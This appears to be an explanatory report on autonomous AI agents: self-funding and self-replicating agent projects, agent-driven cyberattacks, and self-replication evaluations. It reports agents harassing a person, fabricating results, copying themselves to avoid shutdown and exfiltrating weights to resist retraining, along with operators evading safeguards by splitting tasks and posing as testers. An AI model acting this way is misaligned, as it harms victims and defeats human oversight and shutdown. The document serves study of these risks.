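*coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap*

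Li scores agents on how irregularly they post, and counts scores under 0.5 as autonomous and scores over 1 as human-influenced. An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours scores well under 0.5, while one that posts four times within an hour and then waits 14 hours to post again scores well over 1. Li found that 15.3% of the agents were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. Li also traced six viral themes to their first appearance, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Posts against humanity fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06% after a security breach shut the site down and owners had to reconnect their agents. Li takes this to mean that the posts depended on people, though interest in the topic could also have faded by itself.

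These figures are uncertain. They cover only authors with at least five posts, which leaves out 82% of authors, and Li had no posts of known origin to check the method against. In a version dated five days earlier, which covered fewer days and set a lower minimum number of posts, Li classed 36.8% of authors as human-influenced and 26.5% as autonomous. Authors with irregular timing also wrote more promotional and formulaic posts there, which supported the method. Li did not find that relationship in the later version, which used a cruder measure of content.

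Li relies mainly on the shutdown for validation but describes it inconsistently. In one passage, human-influenced agents returned first, making up 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours. In another, agents on a regular cycle resumed before their owners did. The breach reset every agent's login and someone had to reconnect each one, so the order of return is a poor guide to which agents ran unattended afterwards.

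Shambaugh cites the study as evidence for his third explanation, a human posing as the bot. He says that people posing as bots produced an estimated 54% of activity on Moltbook, but the figure is a share of authors with enough posts to classify. It also counts people who prompted a real agent, which is closer to his second explanation.

Timing would be even weaker evidence of whether Rathbun acted independently, because much of its GitHub activity responded to other people, and Shambaugh found that its busiest hours probably reflected when Americans were awake. A regular schedule wouldn't show independence either, since an agent can carry out a malicious standing instruction every four hours. Better evidence would be the full record of messages between launcher and agent, the history of SOUL.md, and the model providers' logs, ideally held by someone other than the launcher. Rathbun's launcher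 used several providers, which ensured that no single company had a complete set of logs.

Shambaugh argues that whether a person directed the attack matters less than people think, because either a person has a cheap, untraceable tool for harassment or an agent attacked someone unprompted. That is largely true for the person attacked, but the distinction matters more for prevention. Requiring approval before an agent publishes would help only with careless operators, while tracing accounts to their owners would do more against malicious ones.

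### Careless, or deliberate?

One reader of Shambaugh's blog compared the launcher's statement to that of a man who pulls a trigger without looking and then disclaims responsibility for whatever he hits. Another thought the launcher's conduct was closer to leaving a gun where a monkey could find it. The second comparison fits the launcher's account better, although the launcher had also given the agent a job and told it not to ask questions.

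The launcher deliberately started the agent, gave it an open-ended goal and public accounts, and told it to answer people by itself. If their account is true, they didn't choose the attack, and they may not have foreseen it, because OpenClaw was only weeks old and Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind. Until the post appeared, they had deliberately left an agent unsupervised and been careless about what it might do to people. This was not misuse, which requires an intention to harm, unless the launcher secretly ordered the post.

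The launcher's conduct over the next six days is harder to excuse. They knew by then that the agent had provoked a backlash, and nothing suggests they had lost the ability to stop it, yet they chose to keep running an agent that had attacked someone. Shambaugh believes they were too interested in the experiment to end it. The only correction they report making was to tell the agent to be more professional.

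## Agents released to earn money and copy themselves

MJ Rathbun's launcher neglected the agent but could apparently have stopped it at any time. Other people have built agents that are meant to keep running without a launcher. They give each agent a cryptocurrency wallet and tell it to earn enough to pay for its own computing. If it earns more than that, it can also pay for copies of itself. Its goal is to survive, which, like ChaosGPT's goal of immortality, has no end point.

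Cryptocurrency makes this practical because any person or program with a wallet's private key, a secret number that authorises payments, can spend the money in it, whereas a bank wants to know which person owns an account. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes an early example, Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey started as performance art. It solicited $50,000 in Bitcoin from Marc Andreessen, who had also followed ChaosGPT on Twitter. A meme coin associated with Truth Terminal, a cryptocurrency that people trade mostly as a joke or a bet, reached a valuation of $1 billion in December 2024.

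### Spore.fun

Later that month, Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which provides computing on protected hardware, launched Spore.fun. Its agents had to raise money and reproduce, or else delete themselves. Hu and Rong followed the project from January to April 2025, reading the original agent's posts on X, tracing payments and interviewing two developers.

The agents ran inside trusted execution environments, sealed-off parts of a processor that hide code and data even from the machine's owner. The owner of an ordinary bot knows its passwords and can empty its wallet, but a Spore.fun agent generated its wallet keys and X login inside the sealed area, where nobody else was supposed to be able to read them.

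Each new agent issued its own meme coin, posted on X to attract buyers, and paid for its computing out of the proceeds. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, a routine created a wallet for a child agent, launched a coin for it, and gave it the parent's settings with random changes, for example to how often it posted. An agent that did not reach the target within a set period, such as 14 days, shut itself down, and any leftover money went into a common fund.

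The valuation is the price of one unit of the coin multiplied by the number of units. A coin with a billion units reaches $500,000 when one unit trades at a twentieth of a cent, even if most units have never changed hands. Agents therefore bred by attracting speculators. They all used the same language model, so breeding didn't make them more capable.

The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations: two children, Adam and Eve, then six, four and one. By 18 May 2025, only the original was still running. It had a coin valued at $1.1 million and about $114,000 in its wallet.

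Other bots did much of the damage by watching the wallets that funded new agents and buying up each new coin the moment it appeared, which left little for ordinary buyers. The developers responded with a patch that launched seven candidate coins and kept the one the bots had affected least. Buyers complained that this was a "pre-announced rug". In a rug, a coin's promoters abandon it and leave buyers with the losses. A later patch held back the coin's address until the early buying looked natural. Spore.fun's founding rule was that only AI may create AI, but people had to keep repairing the process for its agents.

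Hu and Rong were most struck by Adam and Eve, two agents with identical code. When a developer proposed letting the community help design their offspring, Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its children, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong interpret this difference as self-determination that emerged from two weeks of different experiences. Two agents are weak evidence for that, because language models can give different answers to the same question by chance, and trolls had already made an agent repeat an insult by posting it over and over. A person, Tong, then turned the agents' posts into policy by writing separate rules for the two family lines.

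### Automaton

Sigil Wen, the founder of Conway Research, announced Automaton on 17 February 2026. He called it "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", quoted in CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*. Spore.fun's agents had already paid for their own computing and copied themselves, so it is doubtful that Automaton was the first to do at least those two things.

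Wen argued that AI agents were held back by a lack of permission rather than a lack of intelligence, because a person still had to log in or enter a card number before an agent could rent a server. His agent program, Conway Research's *Automaton*, removes that step. According to its instructions, launching an agent takes a few commands. A set-up program generates a wallet and asks for the agent's name, a "genesis prompt" with its first instructions, and the creator's address. The agent then rents servers and buys access to commercial models such as Claude and GPT through Wen's Conway Cloud. It pays in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value.

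The agent uses a leading model when it has enough money. As its funds fall, it switches to a cheaper model and drops non-essential tasks, and it stops when its balance reaches zero. It can edit its own code while running, and it writes its own SOUL.md, the same kind of character file that Rathbun had. In *Web 4.0, perhaps the narrative most needed by cryptocurrency*, Cookie (2026) reports a complaint that this "evolution" amounts to updating software packages and switching to newer models.

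A successful automaton can create a child by renting another server, funding a new wallet and writing a genesis prompt. The child then runs on its own and, according to Cookie's summary of Wen's essay, sends part of its earnings back to its parent.

Conway Research also gave every automaton a "constitution" of three laws, which each child inherits:

1. Never harm anyone physically, financially or psychologically, and do nothing when unsure. This law overrides survival.
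2. Earn money only through honest work that others pay for voluntarily.
3. Never deceive, and let the creator audit every change, but don't obey strangers.

These rules are stricter than anything in Rathbun's file, but they may be easy to get around. Conway Research says the agent can't edit its constitution, but the code is open source, so a launcher can rewrite the laws before starting the agent. The creator's audit happens only after the agent has acted. Conway Research lists three example commands for creators, which check an agent's status, read its logs and give it more money, but none of them stops the agent.

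### Registrations and revenue

More than 18,000 automatons had registered within days, according to *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course, is Automaton's Web4 experiment* (Nancy, 2026). Registration creates an identity for an agent but doesn't show that the agent ever did anything. Automatons are supposed to register on the Base blockchain, using the ERC-8004 standard. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) counted about 51,000 agents of all kinds there, of which 26.9%, or roughly 13,700, had a valid registration file. If all 18,000 automatons were among the agents counted, more than 4,000 of them had no valid file.

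In an interview on 19 February, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen himself estimated that thousands of automatons were checking GitHub for updates, which suggests that they were at least running. But he was buying server credits for them, $1,000 at a time, and the agents used up each batch within minutes. He had maxed out his personal credit cards. So Wen was paying for at least some of the agents that were supposed to earn enough to cover their own running costs.

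Wen was vague about which agents made money, saying that those with a profitable strategy wouldn't advertise it. The project's website claimed that the first automaton was already earning money, according to Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*. A few automatons may have covered their costs, but neither Wen nor the coverage of his launch provides accounts for any automaton. Speculators were again a more visible source of money. Nancy reports that outsiders launched a CONWAY coin that was briefly worth over $11 million and was said to pass some of its trading fees to Wen.

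Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define the point at which an agent can support itself. Over a chosen period, it needs:

*expected revenue ≥ cost of model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts*

Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a different model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent that earned that much and ran at that rate would have about $32 left for all its other costs. The $200 figure comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder, so this shows only that breaking even is conceivable. They also cite a 2025 test in which leading agents completed 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. Current agents would probably do better.

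Some newer agents need very little money to keep running. In September 2026, the podcaster Conor Bronsdon paid $8 for an article by an agent called Sarah Kelly on iLands, a platform where agents pay for their activity with credits. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026) reproduces the article, in which the agent estimates its running costs at between a few hundred and a few thousand credits a day, with about a thousand credits to the dollar. On those figures, $8 would keep it running for a few days to a few weeks. But Bronsdon's payment was the first money it had received from outside the platform. Its earlier income came first from gifts and then from paid tasks the platform provided.

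The latest count of Spore.fun's surviving agents seems to be from May 2025, and there appears to be no public count of automatons still running. Interest in the automaton code continued after its release. It had roughly 1,000 GitHub stars in the first days, and SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research* lists 4,524 about three months after release. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a similar idea, in which servers rent and pay for copies of themselves after a person starts the first one. So far the servers have run in tests on replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a server marketplace, ahead of a full launch.

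### How a survival goal could lead to harm

Neither project told its agents to hurt anyone, and Automaton's rules forbid it, but a survival goal could still lead to harm. Computing costs money, so an agent told to keep running has to earn it. Savings protect the agent when it earns too little, and a copy on another server protects it if its own server is shut down, so it always has a reason to seek more money and make more copies. A person who might switch it off is as much of an obstacle to its goal as running out of money.

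AI safety researchers call the general version of this argument instrumental convergence. An agent with almost any goal will do better if it stays running and has more resources, so agents with very different goals may seek the same things. For example, an agent told to map every cave in Slovenia can't finish if someone deletes it first. Survival is only a means to that agent's goal, and the agent might never reason about it. Automaton makes survival the goal itself and shows the model its balance at every turn.

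Qu and colleagues describe how such an agent could gradually turn to crime by adapting to whatever earns money. Suppose an agent writes product descriptions for online shops, earning $3 a day while costing $4 to run. One shop owner offers it $10 for a batch of fake five-star reviews. The agent accepts, its balance recovers, and it records in its memory that fake reviews pay well. A month later, it is offering them to every shop it can find. The person who launched it never asked for fraud and may not know about it.

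Copying could have the same effect without any agent reasoning about its survival. If a hundred agents try different ways of earning money and only the successful ones can afford children, the most profitable methods spread. A parent that has learned to sell fake reviews can include the method in its child's genesis prompt. An honest agent that falls slightly short of covering its costs each week eventually shuts down. Both projects select which agents reproduce by income, which favours fraud wherever it earns more and goes unpunished.

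Automaton could make matters worse because an agent in the tier just above zero has already switched to a cheaper model. According to Conway Research, the agent is supposed to be "Seeking any path to revenue" at that point, so it would face its hardest choices when its judgement is weakest. The first law is supposed to take priority, and a well-trained model might refuse to commit fraud regardless of the instructions in its files. Qu and colleagues expect such training to make crime less likely, but they don't think it can rule crime out over a long run.

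So far, there is little evidence that this happens. Hu and Rong don't report any Spore.fun agent turning to crime, and the coin launches that angered buyers followed a patch by the developers. The other known cases are mostly a nuisance. Bronsdon asked why an agent called Carl had contacted him and found that it had cold-emailed several podcasts to sell them theme music. Another agent asked the philosopher Toby Ord to help pay to keep it running, according to Entrepreneur's *Researchers Studying AI Consciousness Are Getting Strange Emails*. Both agents sought resources, which fits the argument, but neither did anything worse than send unwanted email.

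### Customers, hosts and off switches

Needing to earn money does not reliably keep an agent honest, because theft and fraud also bring in money. Conway Research nevertheless presents market pressure as a safeguard, claiming that an automaton can survive only through honest work that people choose to pay for. Market pressure does sometimes work this way. Bronsdon read Sarah Kelly's article, asked for edits and paid extra for more detail, so the agent had to satisfy him. But customers can check only what they are buying, and someone who orders fake reviews will be satisfied with them. Spore.fun's agents survived by selling coins to speculators, which is hard to call useful work.

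A stronger objection is that these agents depend on companies that can cut them off. X limits how much an account can post, requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools, and can suspend bots it considers manipulative. Spore.fun's developers kept a killswitch that could end any agent despite the sealed hardware. Automatons rely on Conway Cloud for servers and on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic for models. A launcher could become unable to recall an automaton's children, which have their own wallets and servers, but Wen's company could still shut those servers down. None of the agents described so far therefore amounts to a loss of control.

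Qu and colleagues reply that centralised control affects how common such agents are but can't prevent them entirely, because an agent can spread across several hosts and countries. They say a family of agents persists if it creates working copies faster than others take them down. If it can start three copies a day while hosts shut down two, it grows. An agent that pays for its copies depends on sellers, unlike one that breaks into other people's machines. But a seller has to notice the agent, which looks like any other customer if it pays its bills, and then want to stop it.

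Cutting off an agent's money doesn't reliably stop it either. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) point out that anyone can revive a bankrupt agent on a blockchain by adding money, even decades later. They imagine an agent that keeps trading after its owner dies, while the heirs hold a court order and have nowhere to serve it. They think control would then fall to the businesses the agent relies on, such as stablecoin issuers, which can freeze funds. They describe the underlying infrastructure as having no kill switch, although Hu's earlier study of Spore.fun found that its developers had one. An agent that used an open-weight model on hardware nobody in particular manages could escape its launcher's control more fully, but it would have to do without the leading commercial models.

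A creator who wants a share of the profits has a reason to keep some control over the agent. Qu and colleagues expect that in early projects the creator will share a wallet with the agent's copies or take a cut of their income. With a fully shared wallet, the creator could withdraw the money the copies need to keep running. Qu and colleagues also expect some people to give up both money and control for an experiment or an ideology, so they doubt that legal liability would deter everyone.

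### Buterin's criticism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, answered Wen on X on 19 February 2026 with "Bro, this is wrong." In the post, embedded in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026), he mainly objected to "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs". In other words, the longer an agent acts before a person sees the results and corrects it, the further it can go wrong. He wrote that, for now, this practice produces "slop" rather than anything useful. Once AI becomes truly dangerous, CryptoRank quotes him as saying, it would mean "maximizing the risk of an irreversible anti-human outcome".

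Buterin also objected that Automaton wasn't sovereign, since it ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that Wen was encouraging people to ignore their dependence on central companies, a dependence Ethereum was meant to reduce. "The point of ethereum is to set us free," Buterin wrote, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*.

An automaton's dependence on large companies undermines Wen's claim of sovereignty, but it also means that someone can still stop the agent. If Wen had answered Buterin's complaint about centralisation by moving to open-weight models on decentralised hardware, he would have increased the danger that worried Buterin most. Buterin's two objections are still consistent, because he wants decentralised technology to give people more power and doesn't want independent agents at all. In January 2025 he had already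 described "new forms of independent self-replicating intelligent life" as AI done wrong.

Other people in the cryptocurrency business were more sympathetic. Nancy quotes Nader Dabit, a former head of developer relations at Eigen Labs, who thought the industry needed more such experiments even if this one failed. Wei Dai, a research partner at the investment firm 1kx, argued that telling people not to build such agents was futile and that shaping the platforms the agents run on was better.

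Wen doesn't appear to have replied to Buterin directly. In his interview that day, he argued that it was safer to develop autonomous agents in the open, where others could watch them evolve, than in secret. That argument doesn't address the delay before a person corrects an agent. Publishing the code also shows only how an automaton starts out, and Wen said the agents making money weren't sharing their methods.

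## Criminals and spies who delegate attacks to agents

Automaton's rules forbid crime, even if its survival goal might lead there. Other people launch agents with instructions to commit crimes from the start. Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025) describes an early case, announced by Anthropic in August 2025, in which a hacker used Claude Code to extort at least 17 companies. The hacker let it decide which data to collect and had it write the extortion messages, but still directed the work closely. By September, a better-organised group was leaving far more of the work to agents.

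### GTG-1002 and its approval points

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts as it found them.

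GTG-1002 built a program that divided each attack into small technical jobs and handed them to separate Claude Code agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. The agents were given a much milder goal than the operators had in mind, unlike ChaosGPT's model, which was given all five of its goals, including the destruction of humanity.

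The agents mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the move from looking around to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into the networks, and the final choice of what data to take and keep. In one of Anthropic's examples, agents worked on a break-in for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it. In another, a database theft took the agents two to six hours and a person five to twenty minutes.

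Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical work" and that people contributed the other 10 to 20% of the effort. It bases this on the volume, pattern and pace of requests, which reached several operations per second. Nobody types that fast, so the agents must have been carrying out most of the individual steps. The percentage itself is harder to pin down, because Anthropic doesn't say what it counted. Measured by time, people's share in the two examples comes to somewhere between 1% and 14%:

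*people's share = minutes spent by people ÷ (minutes spent by people + minutes spent by agents)*

But Anthropic could see only what happened inside Claude, so its figures leave out any time the operators spent building their program or checking results elsewhere. They had a lot to check, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, claiming passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. Anthropic says the group had to validate every result carefully, which is hard to reconcile with a two-minute review. The 80 to 90% is therefore best read as a share of the hands-on steps that Anthropic could observe, and the remainder included nearly every decision that could have stopped an attack.

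Security researchers questioned the 80 to 90% claim and the lack of technical evidence for it. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* notes that no independent agency had confirmed the link to China, and quotes a Chinese embassy spokesperson who called it "unfounded speculation". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, praised Anthropic for going public and asked how it had noticed the attack, how it had linked the group to China, and which organisations had been targeted.

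Anthropic's report partly answers the first question, saying that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. It names no victims and gives no evidence for the link to China. It also doesn't publish the underlying records, so nobody outside the company can recalculate the 80 to 90% figure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this way of working had since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. That makes the original account more plausible, but this claim also comes from Anthropic.

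### One hacker and more than 100 companies

Better outside evidence came on 19 October 2026, when the security company NorForge published a report by its principal threat researcher, Snorre Fagerland. He had been searching the web for exposed installations of Cairn, an open-source agent program that divides a goal among several agents and stores their findings. More than 20 of the control panels he found seemed to belong to criminals who had left them unprotected, so he could watch their agents at work.

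Reuters received the report before publication and independently reviewed the most active hacker's records. Its story, which NDTV ran as *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, names the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins among the victims. The hacker wrote instructions in Chinese, which doesn't establish the hacker's nationality.

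The campaign began on 25 September. The hacker outlined some preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters, then directed the agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Three weeks later, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had succeeded at over 100. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, so the successes alone required some 2,300 hours of work. Three weeks is only about 500 hours, so several agents must have been running at once.

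According to TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents*, the hacker wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems, which would make it possible to steal money later. Fagerland, who had no billing records, estimated that the attacks cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in. That is about $4 for each site the agents tried.

Fagerland had assumed that hacking agents would need at least some supervision, but he concluded from these cases that they no longer do. He was especially impressed by one attack in which the agents found no way into a large company's main application, so they searched public records for related systems. They came across a control panel that nobody had told them to look at, and worked for hours until they reported getting the server to run their commands.

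The damage is less clear than the number of break-ins. NDTV reports that Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took, if any. Deere had found no sign that anyone reached sensitive information. SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information, and Cummins was still investigating a report about a site run by one of its suppliers. Since GTG-1002's agents invented some of their successes, a count based on agents' records may also be a little high. But several companies acknowledged a problem, so the campaign was real.

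It is also unclear which model did the hacking. NDTV mentions a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code, while TechRadar describes Claude Code running with a DeepSeek model, which would mean that the agent program came from Anthropic and the model from a Chinese company. Arab48's *مشغّل واحد استخدم وكلاء ذكاء اصطناعي في اختراق سيبراني* (2026) explains that NorForge inferred the model from the name of one component. Which model it was affects who could have noticed the attacks or cut off the agents. Cairn's author couldn't have done either, and wrote on X that Cairn wasn't designed for hacking and that harmful use was "not my intention".

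The agents look less capable in NorForge's wider sample. Arab48 reports more than 1,100 attack projects on 14 panels and says the company estimates that about 10% of tasks succeeded, although goals and standards of success varied. The motives appeared to be financial, with no clear sign of a government sponsor.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found another case in which the hacker delegated less of the work. A Chinese-speaking hacker who used the name knaithe gave orders over Telegram to an agent running on a DeepSeek model. The agent listed possible targets, looked for tools and started attacks without a separate order for each one. But the confirmed impact came from attacks the hacker carried out by hand. Some agents can complete an attack alone, as Fagerland says, but in autumn 2026 this still depended heavily on the target.

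### Which decisions people keep

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases with very different amounts of human supervision. A Russian espionage group's agents automatically rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, until none did. A person made each targeting decision, and people otherwise stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, gave agents general objectives and often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from. One affiliate's agents did nearly all the work of collecting stolen login tokens from more than 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours.

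Anthropic says that people in all these cases have kept "the decisions that matter most to them", such as choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. It adds that more autonomous operations are not necessarily more harmful. A person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, while one Chinese-speaking group left 13 agents running on a schedule to collect mostly public material, including military doctrine and contract notices.

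The same report describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist who wanted to expose political opponents rather than get paid. The hacktivist's agents helped break into at least 14 of 42 targets, including political parties and media organisations. The hacktivist then published a searchable database of people connected with a political movement. Stopping the agents after that would have done little to help people whose details were already online.

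### A drone swarm under development

Another team in Anthropic's report used Claude Code, starting in mid-May 2026, to develop software for a swarm of exploding drones under the names "DronDoc" and "Serafim". Anthropic believes the team was a small group of Russian freelancers. A small language model on each drone was supposed to decide when to attack, observe or return to base. The design let the model choose targets, including a category called "person", and order a detonation without human approval.

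The design was still in development. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded parts of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic describes no flights or strikes. All that is publicly known about the project comes from Anthropic, which banned the accounts and described what the team typed and built. The team claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry and two other state bodies, but Anthropic couldn't verify this. Of nine accounts linked to the group, eight had done only ordinary freelance work.

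Still, unless Anthropic badly misread the evidence, the targeting software was meant for combat and was not a hobby project. The team trained it on footage of fighting in Ukraine and repeatedly used a fixed point in the Donetsk region as its demonstration target.

The project involved two kinds of agent. Claude Code wrote and tested the software, and the team could stop it at any time. The model on the drone would make decisions in flight, perhaps seconds before an explosion. Banning the team's accounts stopped the team from using Claude Code through those accounts, but it would not have affected a finished drone, which wasn't designed to run on Claude.

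### Why most attackers want to be able to stop

ChaosGPT's goals included chaos for its own sake and immortality for the agent. The people who launched the agents in this section wanted money, secrets or a weapon they could aim, all of which depend on most of the world carrying on as before. The October hacker wanted lasting access to payment systems, which is worthless if the shops close. Spies need a government that keeps writing confidential messages. These goals were harmful, but each job ended once the agent had got into a site or copied a database. The thief, not the agent, decides whether to add another shop to the list.

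Criminals and spies have practical reasons to want to be able to recall their agents. An agent that keeps running after it has what they wanted runs up costs and is more likely to get caught. GTG-1002's long-running activity eventually exposed it. An agent may also attack a company with dangerous allies, or destroy data its launcher meant to sell. The drone team had a similar worry, but with lives at stake, since it sorted targets into "enemy" and "friendly" and put Russian systems on a list to spare.

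GTG-1002 required human approval where a mistake would have had serious consequences. The October hacker seems to have dropped approvals almost entirely, which made sense at $4 a site because checking each attempt would have cost more than a failed attempt. But Cairn lets its user follow the agents' steps and results, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that this hacker could not stop them.

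One reason a launcher might give up the ability to call off an agent is that the connection used to stop it can also be a weakness. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator. A drone that decides for itself can then continue its attack, but the operator can no longer call it off. Anthropic doesn't say whether this was why the Russian team wanted autonomy. Criminals face a similar trade-off on the internet, where investigators may follow a control connection back to a suspect. Letting an agent copy itself could protect the operation from a shutdown but also make the agent harder for its launcher to stop.

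People who want revenge may also have less reason to keep control of an agent. A man who expects to go to prison for fraud and blames his former business partner might pay for a server six months in advance and tell an agent to ruin the partner's reputation for as long as the money lasts. He doesn't need to collect anything, and he may even like being unable to stop the agent, because then nobody could pressure him into stopping it. His grudge is still against only one person. People like him are probably rarer than thieves, and most known cases involve people who wanted something back from their agents.

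### Did any agent go too far for its launcher?

According to *The Machine Picked the Target*, from the podcast Dark Perimeter, the agent in the Unit 42 case counted about 647,000 exposed installations of one program and decided which were worth attacking. It also started a file server in its own home directory, which exposed its operator's entire working environment on the open internet, where Unit 42 found it. The operator had wanted the agent to choose targets, but surely not to expose the evidence. The podcast doesn't explain why the agent started the server, but a clumsy attempt to move files seems more likely than anything more deliberate.

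GTG-1002's agents invented results. The people who launched them did not intend this, and it made the attacks less effective. The accounts of GTG-1002, the October attacks and the drone project do not show any agent causing wider harm than the people who launched it wanted.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because an instruction of fewer than 100 characters rules out very little. The October agents could have done many things without disobeying it. When they failed to break into the main system, they switched to a related one, which the hacker hadn't specified but probably welcomed. Anthropic, NorForge and Unit 42 also had much better evidence of what the agents did than of what the people who launched them wanted.

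Legitimate operators sometimes admit that an agent did something they didn't want, but criminals have no reason to. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger kept by the security company Manifold Security of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. Even for these incidents, 92% of the core details about the agents' set-up were not fully disclosed.

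## Whether a launched agent can spread beyond recall

Criminals usually want to be able to stop their agents, but switching off a machine stops an agent only while it runs nowhere else. An agent replicates itself when it installs a working copy of its model, program and instructions on another machine. Suppose a student starts an agent on a rented server in the evening and deletes the server the next morning. If the agent had made two copies by then and each copy had made two more, six copies are still running. The student has no login for the machines they run on and may not know where those machines are.

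Automaton's agents pay for their copies, but an agent that breaks into machines uses computing that someone else pays for, and the machines' owners may not notice.

### Being able to spread and trying to

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI safety group Palisade Research, measured whether agents can copy themselves, not whether they are inclined to. It also summarises some of the history, including the "rogue replication" threat model that the research organisation METR described in 2024. That model treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

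The early tests covered parts of the process. RepliBench, which Black, Stickland and colleagues published in 2025, divided replication into obtaining resources, getting a model's weights (its trained parameters) out, installing them on a new machine, and staying there. In 15 of 20 families of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) said models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies and keep access to them. It cautioned that passing every component wouldn't guarantee success at the whole task. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

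In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested self-replication from start to finish, but on a second machine that the agent could already access. Of 32 models, 11 produced a separate, working copy of themselves. One of the 11 had 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. The agents didn't have to break into the second machine, a step that might well stop an agent in a real attempt.

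Evidence is mixed on whether agents are inclined to copy themselves. Pan and colleagues saw some agents do so without being told to, after the agents noticed during an unrelated task that people planned to shut them down. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without that training. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Researchers can apparently produce the behaviour by creating a situation in which copying helps the agent, but this doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

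Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because RepliBench and the study by Pan and colleagues supported opposite conclusions. Their review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it doesn't include Palisade's results. It also covers only loss of control that no human intended, which excludes agents deliberately launched to spread.

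### One prompt and a vulnerable server

Air and colleagues gave each agent a single prompt telling it to break into a named server and install a full copy of a model and its agent program there. In most runs, the attacking machine and its target were containers (software that behaves like a separate computer) on an isolated network. Nobody approved the agent's steps. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests, even if it never attacked anything itself.

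The table gives the main results. The success rates that Palisade emphasises exclude refusals, and the last column puts the refusals back in.

| Agent's model | Model it copied | Runs | Refused | Working copy, excluding refusals | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 19% | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 31 | 0% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 124 | 62% | 19% | 7% |
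| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 40 | 10% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 82 | 56% | 33% | 15% |

Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, matched GPT-5.4 at 33%. But with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for each figure is roughly 20% to 50%. The two models also used different agent programs, so they may not be equally good at this.

Refusal rates ranged from 0% to 78% across all the experiments, and both extremes came from the same model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. It never refused in 114 runs against one target but refused in 327 of 421 runs against two others.

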